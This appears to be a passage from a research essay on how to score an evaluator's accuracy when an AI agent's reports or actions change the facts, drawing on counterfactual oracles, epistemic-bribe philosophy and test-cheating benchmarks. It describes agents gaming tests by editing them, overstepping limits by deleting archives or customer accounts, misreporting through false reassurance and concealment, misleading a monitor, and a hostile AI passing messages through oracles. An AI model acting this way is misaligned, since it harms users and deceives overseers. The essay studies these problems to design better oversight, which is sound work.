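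A forecast that is accurate for the world in which nobody hears it can be wrong once people do. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the answer affects how hard people work and how much investors contribute. With no answer, the chance of success is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. But by the example's formula, the chance drops to about 0.31 once people hear that forecast. The only single forecasts that would stay correct after publication are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

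A defender of the oracle could say that random erasure creates a real chance that nobody will read the founder's answer, as the premise assumes. Operators can check the oracle's accuracy in the cases where nobody read the answer, so the answer has a clear, testable meaning. This doesn't help the founder, who knows that her own answer was not erased.

A better reply is that readers often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The manager deciding whether to order a disk needs to know that the database will go down without one, and the warning is still useful even though her order makes it false. But the oracle forecasts what happens if nobody reads its answer, which is the same thing only if nobody would then order a disk. Suppose that, without a forecast, she would replace the disk as a precaution half the time. The oracle then correctly reports a 50% chance of an outage. If she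 orders only when a forecast reaches 70%, the report stops her from ordering, and the outage becomes certain. She should have asked what would happen without a new disk.

Users can also try to check when the objection matters. Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's prediction assuming its answer is erased with its prediction without that assumption. A large gap suggests that the answer itself would change the outcome. The comparison isn't always straightforward, because a prediction that accounts for its own publication may have several correct values, as it does for the founder.

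Heitzig would keep the influence, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. He is concerned that the oracle can choose among several self-fulfilling answers, so he would have it report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule. Bengio has also moved towards forecasts about the actual world. In the later Scientist AI design described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system predicts the effects of its own outputs, but training never rewards it for those effects.

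### A true report about a file that the agent then deletes

The no-action standard has a more serious problem with agents that can do more than answer questions. Suppose the manager asks whether an archive of customer records is intact. The agent checks, truthfully tells her that it is, and then deletes it. The answer raises her probability that the archive will be there on Friday from 0.3 to 0.9. Without the agent, the archive would have been there, so the no-action standard gives an improvement of 0.48. Measured against the actual outcome, her accuracy has fallen by 0.72.

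The agent didn't lie, since its report was true when the manager heard it. But the definition of deception that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund use can still cover the case. On Friday the manager believes the archive exists, and the agent knows it doesn't. If the agent reassured her so that she wouldn't make a copy, it deceived her about Friday. A standard under which this is a clear gain in accuracy can't serve on its own as a test of honest influence.

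Measuring accuracy against the world in which the agent had not acted also penalises the agent for admitting what it did. If the agent tells the manager about the deletion, her probability that the archive exists falls from 0.9 to zero. The archive would still exist if the agent had not acted, so her accuracy measured against that world falls by 0.99. If the agent says nothing, her score doesn't change. Training on this score would therefore favour agents that conceal the changes they make, whether harmful or useful.

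A defender might reply that this reference world leaves out too much. We could remove only the agent's report and keep the deletion. The archive is then missing from the reference world too, so the manager's belief counts as false. Erasure works this way, because it hides what the agent said without undoing anything else the agent did.

But if the reference world keeps the agent's other actions, the agent can still raise its score through sabotage. An agent that overloads a server and forecasts its failure will score well, because the server fails whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if nothing the system chooses can affect the outcome once the draw has erased its answer. That is plausible for an oracle that can only answer questions, but not for an agent with access to the server.

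Armstrong discusses a more general method for systems that act. The developer names the routes by which the system must not influence the outcome, then calculates the system's score as though everything on those routes had happened as it would under some default action. Effects by other routes still count. If the only forbidden route is the manager reading the report, the method catches the deleted archive but rewards overloading the server. If the developer also forbids influence through changes to files and servers, the method stops rewarding the overload but no longer catches the deletion.

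### Influence through other agents

Even when an agent can only answer questions, other systems can affect the world in which it doesn't act. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If users do, the first oracle learns to predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, but the users wanted to know what would happen if they read neither.

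Suppose two oracles each have one answer in 100 erased before anyone reads it, chosen at random and independently for each oracle. The first oracle is trained on the cases where its own answer was erased, but in 99% of those cases people have read the second oracle's answer. Training only when both answers are erased would use one question in 10,000. With ten oracles, it would use one in 10²⁰.

Suppose two oracles forecast whether the project will be cancelled, and the chance of cancellation is 0.24 + 0.4p after staff read a forecast of p. When one forecast is erased, staff react to the other as they would to a single forecast. If we ignore the rare cases in which both are erased, each oracle learns to predict the effect of the other's forecast. If both start at 0.9, they follow the same path as a single forecaster trained on published forecasts and settle at the fixed point, 0.4, so neither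 reports the chance of cancellation without a forecast.

With the bank-run function used by Oesterheld and colleagues, two oracles that both start above 0.6 would settle on a forecast of 0.9, and the bank would probably collapse. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* describes the same mechanism for groups that separately build oracles for the stock market, and concludes that the oracles would eventually learn to make manipulative predictions. The calculation here supports a weaker conclusion. Neither oracle gains by distorting its own answer, since nobody reads that answer when it is scored. But the accurate forecast again depends on published forecasts, and the oracles can settle on a harmful one.

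The groups could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all their answers disappeared together. But competing firms would have to agree on the draw, and every user would lose every forecast at once. The rules of *Contest* took a simpler approach and generally forbade more than one oracle on the same problem.

Influence can also come from a later time. One entrant in the contest proposed that users who received no answer should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message. The same entrant warned that if a hostile AI took control in the world without an answer, it could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the world where the takeover hadn't happened. If several oracles had overlapping forecasting periods, a message could pass from one to the next and travel back much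 further than a week.

The discussion produced a partial remedy. After an erasure, users stop consulting oracles until the forecasting period has ended, and insurance compensates them for the lost answers. This breaks the chain between oracles, but a hostile AI could still send a message back through a single oracle.

### Removing an incentive without informing the evaluator

The no-action standard is most useful as a training reward for a system that only makes forecasts. If the system can affect the outcome only through its answer, and no similar system is answering the same question, erasing the answer removes the reward for steering events. The operators don't need to know how people would have reacted to the answer.

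That is a claim about the reward, and the trained system might still behave differently. *Counterfactual Oracles* criticises Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling their designs safe without qualification. Training might produce a model that pursues something other than a good score on the current question. The oracle might also give answers that help a hostile agent it predicts will seize control of the scoring system.

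The standard is much less useful for telling an evaluator what is true now. She can use a no-action forecast if she knows that her reading it makes little difference, or if she wants to know what would happen without it. But a manager who plans to restore customer records on Friday needs to know whether the archive still exists after everything the agent has done. The agent can score perfectly against the no-action world and still leave her with a false belief about the archive.

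## Should a belief get credit for a truth that it helped to bring about?

An agent that deletes an archive changes the facts behind someone else's beliefs. Philosophers have debated a simpler problem, in which a person's own belief changes the facts it is about. The debate began as a challenge to accuracy-first epistemology, a theory of rational belief. According to this theory, as Konek and Levinstein (2017) explain in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, accuracy is the fundamental good that beliefs can have, and we should follow the rules of rational belief because doing so helps us to be accurate. Its defenders call degrees of belief credences, and score them with a measure such as Brier loss.

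### An epistemic bribe

Early arguments for the view assumed that a person's credences don't affect what they are about. In 2013, Hilary Greaves published several cases in which this assumption is false. Konek and Levinstein consider one of them, known as Imps, the most troubling.

Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in plain view. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If q is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − q/2 of coming out to play. Emily knows all this.

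Suppose she believes what she sees, so q = 1. Each of the other ten children then has a one-half chance of coming out, and the best she can do is give each a credence of 0.5. She loses 0.25 on each of them whatever happens, so her total Brier loss is 2.5. Now suppose she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, so q = 0. The other ten children will then certainly come out, and she can give each a credence of 1. She loses 1 on the child she can see and nothing on the others.

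If she always matches her other credences to the resulting chances, her expected loss is

(1 − q)² + 10 × (q/2)(1 − q/2) = 1 + 3q − 1.5q²,

which rises steadily from 1 at q = 0 to 2.5 at q = 1. Someone who wanted only accurate beliefs would therefore deny the obvious. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. The exact numbers depend on Brier loss, but Konek and Levinstein note that a similar case exists for any measure of accuracy.

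Two of Greaves's other cases involve a single claim. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence in success. A credence of x has an expected loss of x(1 − x), so he can guarantee perfect accuracy by being certain of success or certain of failure. In Promotion, an insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, so Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. Her expected loss is lowest at 0.5, the only credence that matches the chance it produces.

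### Counting all of Emily's beliefs

One response is that the sum leaves out most of what Emily believes. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, point out that her credences in eleven claims commit her to credences in every combination of them. One combination is the claim that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily believes her eyes, her credence in this claim is 0.5, which matches its chance. If she takes the bribe, the claim becomes certainly true, but her credence in it falls to zero. The bribe makes her credences in other combinations more accurate, such as the claim that the first two summerhouse children both come out.

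Joyce and Weatherson count every claim that can be built from the original eleven. Emily's average loss is then about 0.25 if she believes her eyes and 0.5 if she takes the bribe, because taking it makes her completely wrong about half of all the claims. They prove that taking the bribe also gives her a worse score under a broad class of other proper scoring rules.

They concede that smaller bribes may still pay, and this turns out to be true in Greaves's own case. If Emily doubts the child in front of her without ruling it out, her expected average loss over all the claims is

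¼ × [1 + s¹⁰(2q² − 4q + 1)], where s = (1 − q/2)² + (q/2)².

This is lowest when q is about 0.4:

| Credence in the visible child | Credence in each other child | Total loss, 11 claims | Average loss, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.2498 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.2485 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5000 |

The gain is only about half of one percent, but Emily still scores best by doubting what she can plainly see. Counting more claims reduces the gain but doesn't explain what is wrong with pursuing it this way.

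The choice of which claims to count also matters for ordinary forecasts. In another of Joyce and Weatherson's examples, one forecaster expects a single storm during the week, with a 75% chance of rain on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. A second forecaster expects no rain at all. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, the first forecaster's total loss is 1.125 and the second's is 1, so the second scores better, although only the first foresaw a storm. If we add the claim that it will rain at some point in the week, the totals become 1.125 and 2. Anyone measuring an evaluator's accuracy has to choose a list of claims, and a short list can make the wrong beliefs score better even when nobody has influenced the facts.

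### Fitting the world and making it fit

Konek and Levinstein accept that taking the bribe would produce more accuracy on the eleven claims, but they deny that this makes Emily's beliefs rational. They distinguish having certain credences from the act of adopting them. They judge an act by its results and a belief by how well it fits the world, so causing the fit doesn't make a belief any better as a belief.

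The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the shopping list, and beliefs are like the detective's record.

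The distinction leads to two different calculations. Let I(b, w) be the inaccuracy of a set of credences b if the world is w. The two expected inaccuracies are

for the act of adopting b: Σ P(w, if she adopted b) × I(b, w)

for the state b: Σ P(w) × I(b, w).

The first calculation lets the probabilities change with the credences being assessed. The second holds the probabilities fixed to find which credences best describe the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein use the second to judge whether beliefs are rational. On their account, a person is irrational if she prefers other credences to her own, or ought to prefer them given her evidence.

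Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She has evidence that the visible child is there and that the other ten will come out, so a credence of 1 in all eleven claims would describe her situation perfectly. She is irrational because she ought to prefer those credences to her own. But if she actually adopted them, each of the ten would have a one-half chance of coming out, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5.

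In Leap, every credence is rational because each matches the chance it creates, while in Promotion only 0.5 is rational. For a single claim, the rational credences are the fixed points that Oesterheld and colleagues studied in forecasts. If Alice's boss will certainly promote her when her credence is below one half and certainly won't otherwise, no credence is rational. Konek and Levinstein accept this consequence and describe a similar choice between two buttons, where whichever button a person prefers pays less.

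Konek and Levinstein argue that a rational believer need not choose whichever beliefs produce the most accuracy, because many other choices also produce accuracy. For example, reading your sister's diary would give you more accurate beliefs about her, but you aren't an irrational believer if you respect her privacy. They conclude that choosing an act for the accuracy it produces is a practical matter, even when the act is adopting a belief.

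James Joyce had already made a similar distinction in 2013, using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is inside. But if someone offered the player a pill beforehand that would make her take only the closed box, these theorists would recommend the pill and still call her later choice irrational. Likewise, it could be sensible to bring about a belief that is irrational to hold. Joyce has since added that we need credences to make estimates and decisions. Someone who takes a bribe adopts a credence for its effects, not because she wants to rely on it.

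The main difficulty for this response is that it fits poorly with the original motive for accuracy-first epistemology. If rational rules get their authority from helping us to be accurate, it is odd that they sometimes require credences we know will be less accurate than others we could have had. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy. A man who wants his partner to receive a present she desires could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match present to desire more reliably than trying to work out what she wants, but in the wrong way. The analogy makes their view attractive, but it also shows that they value more than the match between belief and world, since they care which of the two changed to produce it.

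Konek and Levinstein also need an outside check on Emily's beliefs. Because Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, her beliefs look ideal when judged by her own credences, even if she is certain that no child is in front of her. They therefore add a principle that she should estimate accuracy using the chances her evidence supports, whenever she knows them. They admit that this principle would fail if the bribe were for having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

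### Does rational belief aim at the truth?

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr thinks the conflict is deeper. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. As in Leap, certainty either way guarantees a perfectly accurate belief, while a credence of 0.5 guarantees a loss of 0.25.

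Carr argues that the evidence can nevertheless support 0.5. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information also favours neither success nor failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

Carr concludes that accuracy-first philosophers have to choose. If they let expected accuracy depend on the effects of a belief, rational belief does aim at accuracy, but they lose familiar rules such as the standard way of updating on new evidence. If they hold the world fixed, they keep the rules but can no longer show that following them brings us closer to the truth. Carr chooses to hold the world fixed. She admits that the fixed-world calculation still lacks a justification, and that until someone supplies one it is "just so much uninterpreted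 formalism".

The choice also affects proper scoring rules. If you have a credence of 0.5 in the handstand case and take the effects of belief into account, you no longer expect that credence to be the most accurate, and Carr argues that no measure of accuracy can restore this property in general. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that philosophers have conflated two projects under the name of epistemic decision theory, and that the property can't hold in the project they think deserves the name.

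Michael Caie takes the other option in Carr's choice. In a variant that Carr uses to explain Caie's position, you will do the handstand only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 that you will succeed and zero that you won't, for a total loss of 0.25. The best pair that adds up to 1, as the laws of probability require, has a loss of 0.5. Caie concludes that it can be rational to have credences that break those laws.

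Someone who treated those credences as fair betting prices would sell a $1 bet on success for 50 cents and give away a $1 bet on failure. She would then lose 50 cents whatever happened. Caie can reply that this loss is a practical problem, not a flaw in the beliefs, but an evaluator needs beliefs she can act on.

Carr also describes a case that is a problem for Konek and Levinstein. Suppose that whatever credence you adopt in a claim, its chance will be 0.5 higher or lower than that credence. The one exception is a credence of 0.79, which will produce a chance of exactly 0.79. By their test, 0.79 is the only rational credence. Carr raises the case against a different proposal, which measures how close a credence is to the chance, and comments that the case gives no reason to think the evidence supports 0.79. A credence can therefore match the chance it produces without being a good response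 to the prior evidence.

Carr would still deny that Emily's gain in accuracy is a sign that she believes well, and so would Konek and Levinstein. They argue convincingly that rational belief responds to how things are, and that Emily ignores her best evidence when she denies that the child she can see is there. They disagree about whether responding to how things are can still be called aiming at accuracy.

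### Which world should we hold fixed?

Own-world scoring, which judges each belief in the world where the person would hold it, corresponds to the calculation for acts. It therefore approves of Emily's bribe. The actual-outcome and no-action standards both hold a world fixed, but in Imps the result still depends on which one:

| Credence in the visible child; in each of the others | Loss in the world where she believes her eyes | Loss in the world where she takes the bribe |
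|---|---|---|
| 1; 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0; 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1; 1 | 5 | 0 |

The honest credences in the first row beat the bribed ones in the second in the world where Emily believes her eyes, but lose to them by the same 1 to 2.5 as before in the world where she takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein can still reject the bribe in that second world because they compare Emily's credences with every alternative, including the third row. A test that compares only the beliefs someone had before and after an influence would leave out alternatives like the third row.

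Emily's case is also simpler than the manager's because only Emily changes the facts. When an agent overloads a server to make its own warning true, the manager's belief fits the world, but she did nothing to make it fit. Konek and Levinstein distinguish between fitting the world and making it fit, which lets us approve of her belief while giving the agent no credit for the sabotage. But to judge whether the agent's influence improved her accuracy, we still have to choose between a world with an overloaded server and one where the agent left it alone. We can't use the distinction to choose, because her belief didn't affect the server in either world.

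The same gap appears in Anscombe's story. Suppose a stranger tells the detective that the man has bought margarine. She writes it down, and the stranger then swaps the butter in the man's basket for margarine. Her record matches the basket as it is now but not as it would have been without the stranger. Under Anscombe's principle, a mismatch would be a mistake in the record, but the principle doesn't specify which basket to check when we want to know whether the stranger informed her.

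## How should accuracy be judged when the agent's job is to change the world?

The stranger had no right to swap the butter for margarine, but many AI agents have been asked to change something. A coding agent, for example, has failed if it leaves a program exactly as it found it. The outcome shift is the purpose of such an agent's work, and both standards work badly in that case.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online booking service crashes whenever more than a few hundred customers use it at once, because of a fault in its code. On Friday the manager asks an agent to repair it. The agent then raises her probability that the service will be up on Monday from 0.3 to 0.9. It might do any of four things:

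- repair the fault
- delete the accounts of the busiest customers, so that the load stays too low to cause a crash
- edit the status page so that it shows green whatever the service is doing
- do nothing except reassure her

Assume for now that nobody else would have repaired the service, so without the agent it would have been down on Monday.

### Good work lowers the score

By the no-action standard, the manager's accuracy changes by −0.72 in all four cases, so the agent that repairs the service gets the same score as the agent that does nothing and lies about it.

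When accuracy is judged against the no-action world, the improvement for any claim that would be false without the agent is p₀² − p₁², which is negative whenever the manager's belief in the claim rises. People usually give an agent a job because the result wouldn't happen otherwise, so the claim that it has happened is false in the no-action world. Reports about the agent's own actions always have this problem. "I have replaced the faulty code" is false in any world where the agent did nothing, so the manager loses accuracy by believing it, however good the work was.

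The penalty also grows as the repair becomes more effective. Suppose the service has a chance q of being up without the agent and a chance r after the repair. If the manager correctly believes q and the agent honestly tells her r, her expected improvement in accuracy is −(r − q)². An agent that raises the chance by 10 percentage points loses 0.01, and one that raises it by 60 points loses 0.36. Under the actual-outcome standard, the same reports gain 0.01 and 0.36.

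A developer who rewarded an agent for both uptime and no-action accuracy would therefore train it to repair the service and convince the manager that it was still broken. If the manager's probability that the service was working fell from 0.3 to zero, her no-action accuracy would improve by 0.09, and she might pay for a second repair.

The no-action standard still works for diagnosis. Before repairing anything, the agent has to find out why the service crashes. Its later actions can't change whether a fault in the code was causing the crashes on Friday, so a claim about that cause is equally accurate under both standards.

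### What exactly does the manager believe?

The actual-outcome standard distinguishes the repair from the empty reassurance. It may also expose the deleted accounts and the edited status page, depending on which claim we score. The table gives the improvement for three claims about Monday that would all have been false without the agent, assuming that her probability for each rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

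| What the agent does | "The status page shows green" | "The service is up" | "Every current customer can use the service" | No-action standard, any of these claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | +0.48 | +0.48 | +0.48 | −0.72 |
| Deletes busy accounts | +0.48 | +0.48 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Edits the status page | +0.48 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Only reassures her | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 |

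If we score only the claim about the status page, editing the page scores as well as repairing the fault. If we score only the claim that the service is up, deleting the accounts scores as well as the repair. Adding the scores for all three claims gives +1.44 for the repair, +0.24 for the deletions, −0.96 for the edited page and −2.16 for the reassurance. We get this sensible order only because the list contains a claim that each bad method makes false. A manager who had never imagined an agent deleting customers would probably have left out the claim that the deletions make false.

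Suppose instead that the agent openly tells her about the deletions. Her probability that every current customer can use the service falls from 0.3 to zero, which improves her accuracy by 0.09, and her other two beliefs are also accurate. Like the agent that announced it would destroy a server, this one deceives nobody, but it leaves the manager with a booking service that her best customers can't use.

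### Coding agents that make the tests pass

Programmers check software with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. The claim that all tests pass has the same weakness as the claim that the status page shows green, because an agent can make it true without making the program work.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. They took tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, they changed one expected answer, for example by requiring a prime-number checker to classify 7 as not prime. In the conflicting version, they added a second test that required a different answer for the same input. Each version had 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems. They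 told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification. No program that follows the specification can pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. o3 passed 49% of the conflicting project tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The researchers had another model classify the successful cheats on those tasks. More than 79% of the cheats by the Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, consisted of altering the tests. In one case, a faulty test required two values to be different objects, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed "is not" to "is".

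After an edit like that, a manager's belief that all the tests pass is true. If the probability she gives it has risen from 0.3 to 0.9, her accuracy has improved by 0.48 by the actual-outcome standard and fallen by 0.72 by the no-action standard. The no-action figure would have been the same if the agent had repaired a real fault. Neither figure shows that the program still breaks its specification.

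She could ask for a narrower claim, such as that all the tests pass and nobody has altered them. An agent can make that true too, by writing a program that recognises the input in the faulty test and returns the answer the test requires. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer alter them but could still write such programs. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

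More recently, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, gave the short problems to two open-weight models and classified 49 of 400 completed runs as misbehaviour. The models altered tests in 16 of those runs and fitted their code to a faulty test in the other 33. They had to give a reason for each action, and in 44 of the 49 runs they disclosed the cheat in a stated reason.

Even when a task is possible, software that passes its tests may not work. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build systems ranging from small data-processing tools to operating system kernels. The agents can see tests of individual features but not the tests that combine features as a real user would. The difference between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with the complexity of the task.

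### Mistakes in the statement and mistakes in the performance

An agent that edits a failing test is like Anscombe's shopper crossing out "butter" on his list because he has margarine in his basket. The list now matches the basket, but he still hasn't bought butter. His mistake is in what he bought, whereas if a detective recording his purchases wrote down the wrong item, the mistake would be in the record. Like the shopping list, tests normally specify what should happen, so when a program fails one, the programmer should change the program.

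The impossible tasks are an exception because their tests are wrong and contradict the specification. *ImpossibleBench* asked the agents to report such conflicts. In ordinary work, a programmer may properly correct a faulty test. Whether the edit is a correction or a cheat depends on which document takes priority, and the agents had been told that the specification did.

Anscombe draws a related distinction between forecasts and statements of intention. "The service will be up on Monday" can be either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's description of her own future action expresses an intention if we can ask her "Why?", meaning her reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses someone who says she is going to fail an exam. She has stated an intention if her answer to "Why?" explains why failing attracts her, but a forecast if she offers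 only evidence that she will fail.

A forecast and a statement of intent go wrong in different ways. Suppose that on Friday the agent inspects the logs and forecasts that the service will recover without help. If the service is down on Monday, the forecast was mistaken. If the agent instead says on Friday that it will repair the service and then botches the repair, the mistake is in the work. The agent should finish the repair, and changing its earlier statement wouldn't help.

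This distinction explains why the no-action standard gives an odd result for the repair. The standard compares the agent's stated intention with a world where the agent does nothing. A mismatch doesn't count against the intention, because the intention was never meant to describe what would happen without the agent. Similarly, a shopping list isn't wrong just because the shopper would have bought nothing if he had stayed at home.

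The manager isn't doing the repair, so her belief about Monday is a forecast even if the agent's statement was an intention. Her belief has to fit the facts, as the detective's record does. Her evidence includes the agent's intention and its history of successful repairs, but that history helps only if the agent intends to repair this fault. Similarly, the *Guide* notes that a person's claim to always do what she wants is evidence that she will fail an exam only if we suppose that she intends to fail it.

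You can't tell a failed attempt from a lie by a single score. If the agent sincerely promises a repair and fails, the manager's accuracy falls by 0.72, the same as if it had never meant to try. Over many jobs, though, an agent that gives a 90% chance and succeeds nine times in ten improves her accuracy by an average of 0.36, while one that only reassures her reduces it by 0.72 every time.

Anscombe's distinction helps less with the deleted accounts. The agent said the service would be up, and it was, so the statement and the performance match. To find the fault, we have to keep asking why. The agent deleted the accounts to reduce the load, and it reduced the load to keep the service up. The manager wanted the service up so that her customers could make bookings, and the deletions defeated that purpose. Asking an agent what it did can also reveal its method. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found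 that Claude models disclosed all 55 of their cheats on impossible tasks when asked for a final report, although two of the models had mentioned none of their 52 cheats while working.

### The world after the work but before the message

We could give the agent credit for the repair by choosing a reference world in which it does its work but never sends the manager its message. The manager's belief then counts as accurate if it matches the result of that work.

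As with the overloaded server, a reference world that keeps everything else the agent did rewards the wrong method, because deleting the accounts earns the same +0.48 as repairing the fault. The proposal is more promising if the reference world keeps only the assigned work. The deleted accounts then reappear and their owners overload the service, so the status page goes back to red. The manager's belief that the service is up then counts as false, and only the repair still earns +0.48.

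This version also gives a sensible answer in all three basic cases about the company's computers. The backup that had already finished exists whether or not the agent shows anyone the log. The promised backup exists because making it was the assigned work. The database goes down because nobody received the warning, so the warning counts as accurate. Each case earns +0.48, and neither the actual-outcome standard nor the no-action standard gives that score in all three.

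The proposal suits reports on finished work much better than promises, because promised work may depend on the message itself. Suppose the agent can't install its repair until the manager approves a restart, and she approves because the agent tells her that the repair will work. Without the message, she wouldn't have approved the restart and the service wouldn't be working, so her belief counts as false under the proposal even though the agent was right and did what it promised.

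Removing unassigned actions from the reference world also removes any harm they do. Suppose the agent repairs the fault, tells the manager that the service will be up, and then switches off the server to save electricity. The switch-off wasn't part of the job, so the service still works in the reference world, and the agent scores +0.48 for the manager's false belief. As with the deleted archive, the agent scores worse if it admits what it did.

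### Allowing some causal routes and blocking others

A more flexible approach is to specify how the agent may influence the outcome. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for an agent's reward, and its framework covers the method of blocked routes that Armstrong discusses. The paper is about "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to say what we want for these parts, and an agent can easily do harm by manipulating them.

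Their method starts with a causal graph, in which arrows run from the agent's action, through the things it affects, to the reward. The agent has an incentive to control something if a route from its action to its reward passes through that thing. The developer removes the incentive by cutting the routes from the action to the delicate part, and calculates the reward as

score of action a = U(a, Z_d),

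where U is the usual reward and Z_d is the state the delicate part would have been in under some default action d.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. This method doesn't require anyone to decide how bad it is to push people into rivers, which matters when the thing being protected is harder to value.

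We can use Farquhar and colleagues' construction to define a reference world, although they don't score anyone's beliefs. In the booking example, we permit the route from the agent through the faulty code to the service, and block the routes through the customer accounts and through direct edits to the status page. Then only the repair makes the manager's belief accurate. Unlike the previous proposal, this one can also permit some effects of a message but not others. For example, it could let the agent's report prompt the approval for a restart, but not discourage the manager from checking whether the service works.

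In the reference world, we need to block the agent's own edits to the status page while letting the service change the page in the usual way. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default state of a delicate part of the world, one of which is to freeze it at its current value. But if we froze the status page on Friday, it would still be red on Monday in the reference world, even after a proper repair.

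A true belief can also count as false. Suppose the service can handle 300 customers at once and 500 want to use it. The agent's partial repair raises capacity to 400 and its deletions reduce demand to 350, so a belief that the service will stay up is true. In the reference world, where the deletions are blocked, demand stays at 500 and the service crashes. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to pay the agent, because it shows that the assigned work wasn't enough. But it would mislead a manager deciding whether to advertise the service on Monday, because the service will actually stay up.

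Experiments often can't determine the score. Suppose the repair makes the service faster, and the extra speed attracts new customers who increase the load. To exclude the effect that runs through customer numbers, we have to combine the repaired service with the customers the unrepaired one would have had, and no single world contains both. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step, though a simulation can calculate them under further assumptions.

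Removing an incentive doesn't prevent harmful side effects either. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system where users become more interested in whatever they are shown. It slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the environment, such as users' tastes, tends to remain intact when the agent's actions aren't aimed at it.

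One could instead use the method as intended and treat the manager's beliefs as the delicate part. The agent would then gain nothing by misleading her, but also nothing by informing her.

### Who decides what the job was?

Both proposals depend on a judgment about what the agent was supposed to do, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy. Suppose one manager asks the agent to repair the code, and another tells it to keep the service up on Monday even if it has to delete accounts. Both agents delete the same accounts and send the same message, and both managers' confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The deletion is assigned work only in the second case, so the first manager's accuracy falls by 0.72 and the second's improves by 0.48, even though their beliefs and the state of the service are identical.

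Real instructions are often less clear than these. Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings on the conflicting short problems. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so an agent that passed the tests could claim to have done part of what it was asked. With that wording, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. When the instructions told them to stop if a test was flawed, the rates fell to 1% and 33%, respectively. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers only dropped the request to pass the tests, so ambiguity wasn't the whole explanation.

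The same judgment can greatly change a measurement. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the longest tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and METR didn't consider any of the values reliable.

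An agent might also influence the evaluator's judgment of what its job was, which a test of honest influence depends on. In one of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from preferring outdated settings. It kept the preference that the faulty test required and justified this as backward compatibility. A second model, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. If the evaluator decides what the job was after hearing from the agent, the agent can improve its score by persuading her that deleting accounts was part of the job.

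The best reply is that anyone who delegates work already has to make this judgment, and can make it before the agent starts. The manager could write that the agent may change the code and restart the server, may not touch accounts or the status page, and must ask about anything else. The agent then can't improve its score by reinterpreting the job. Giving agents a way to ask can help too. When Zhong and colleagues let them stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

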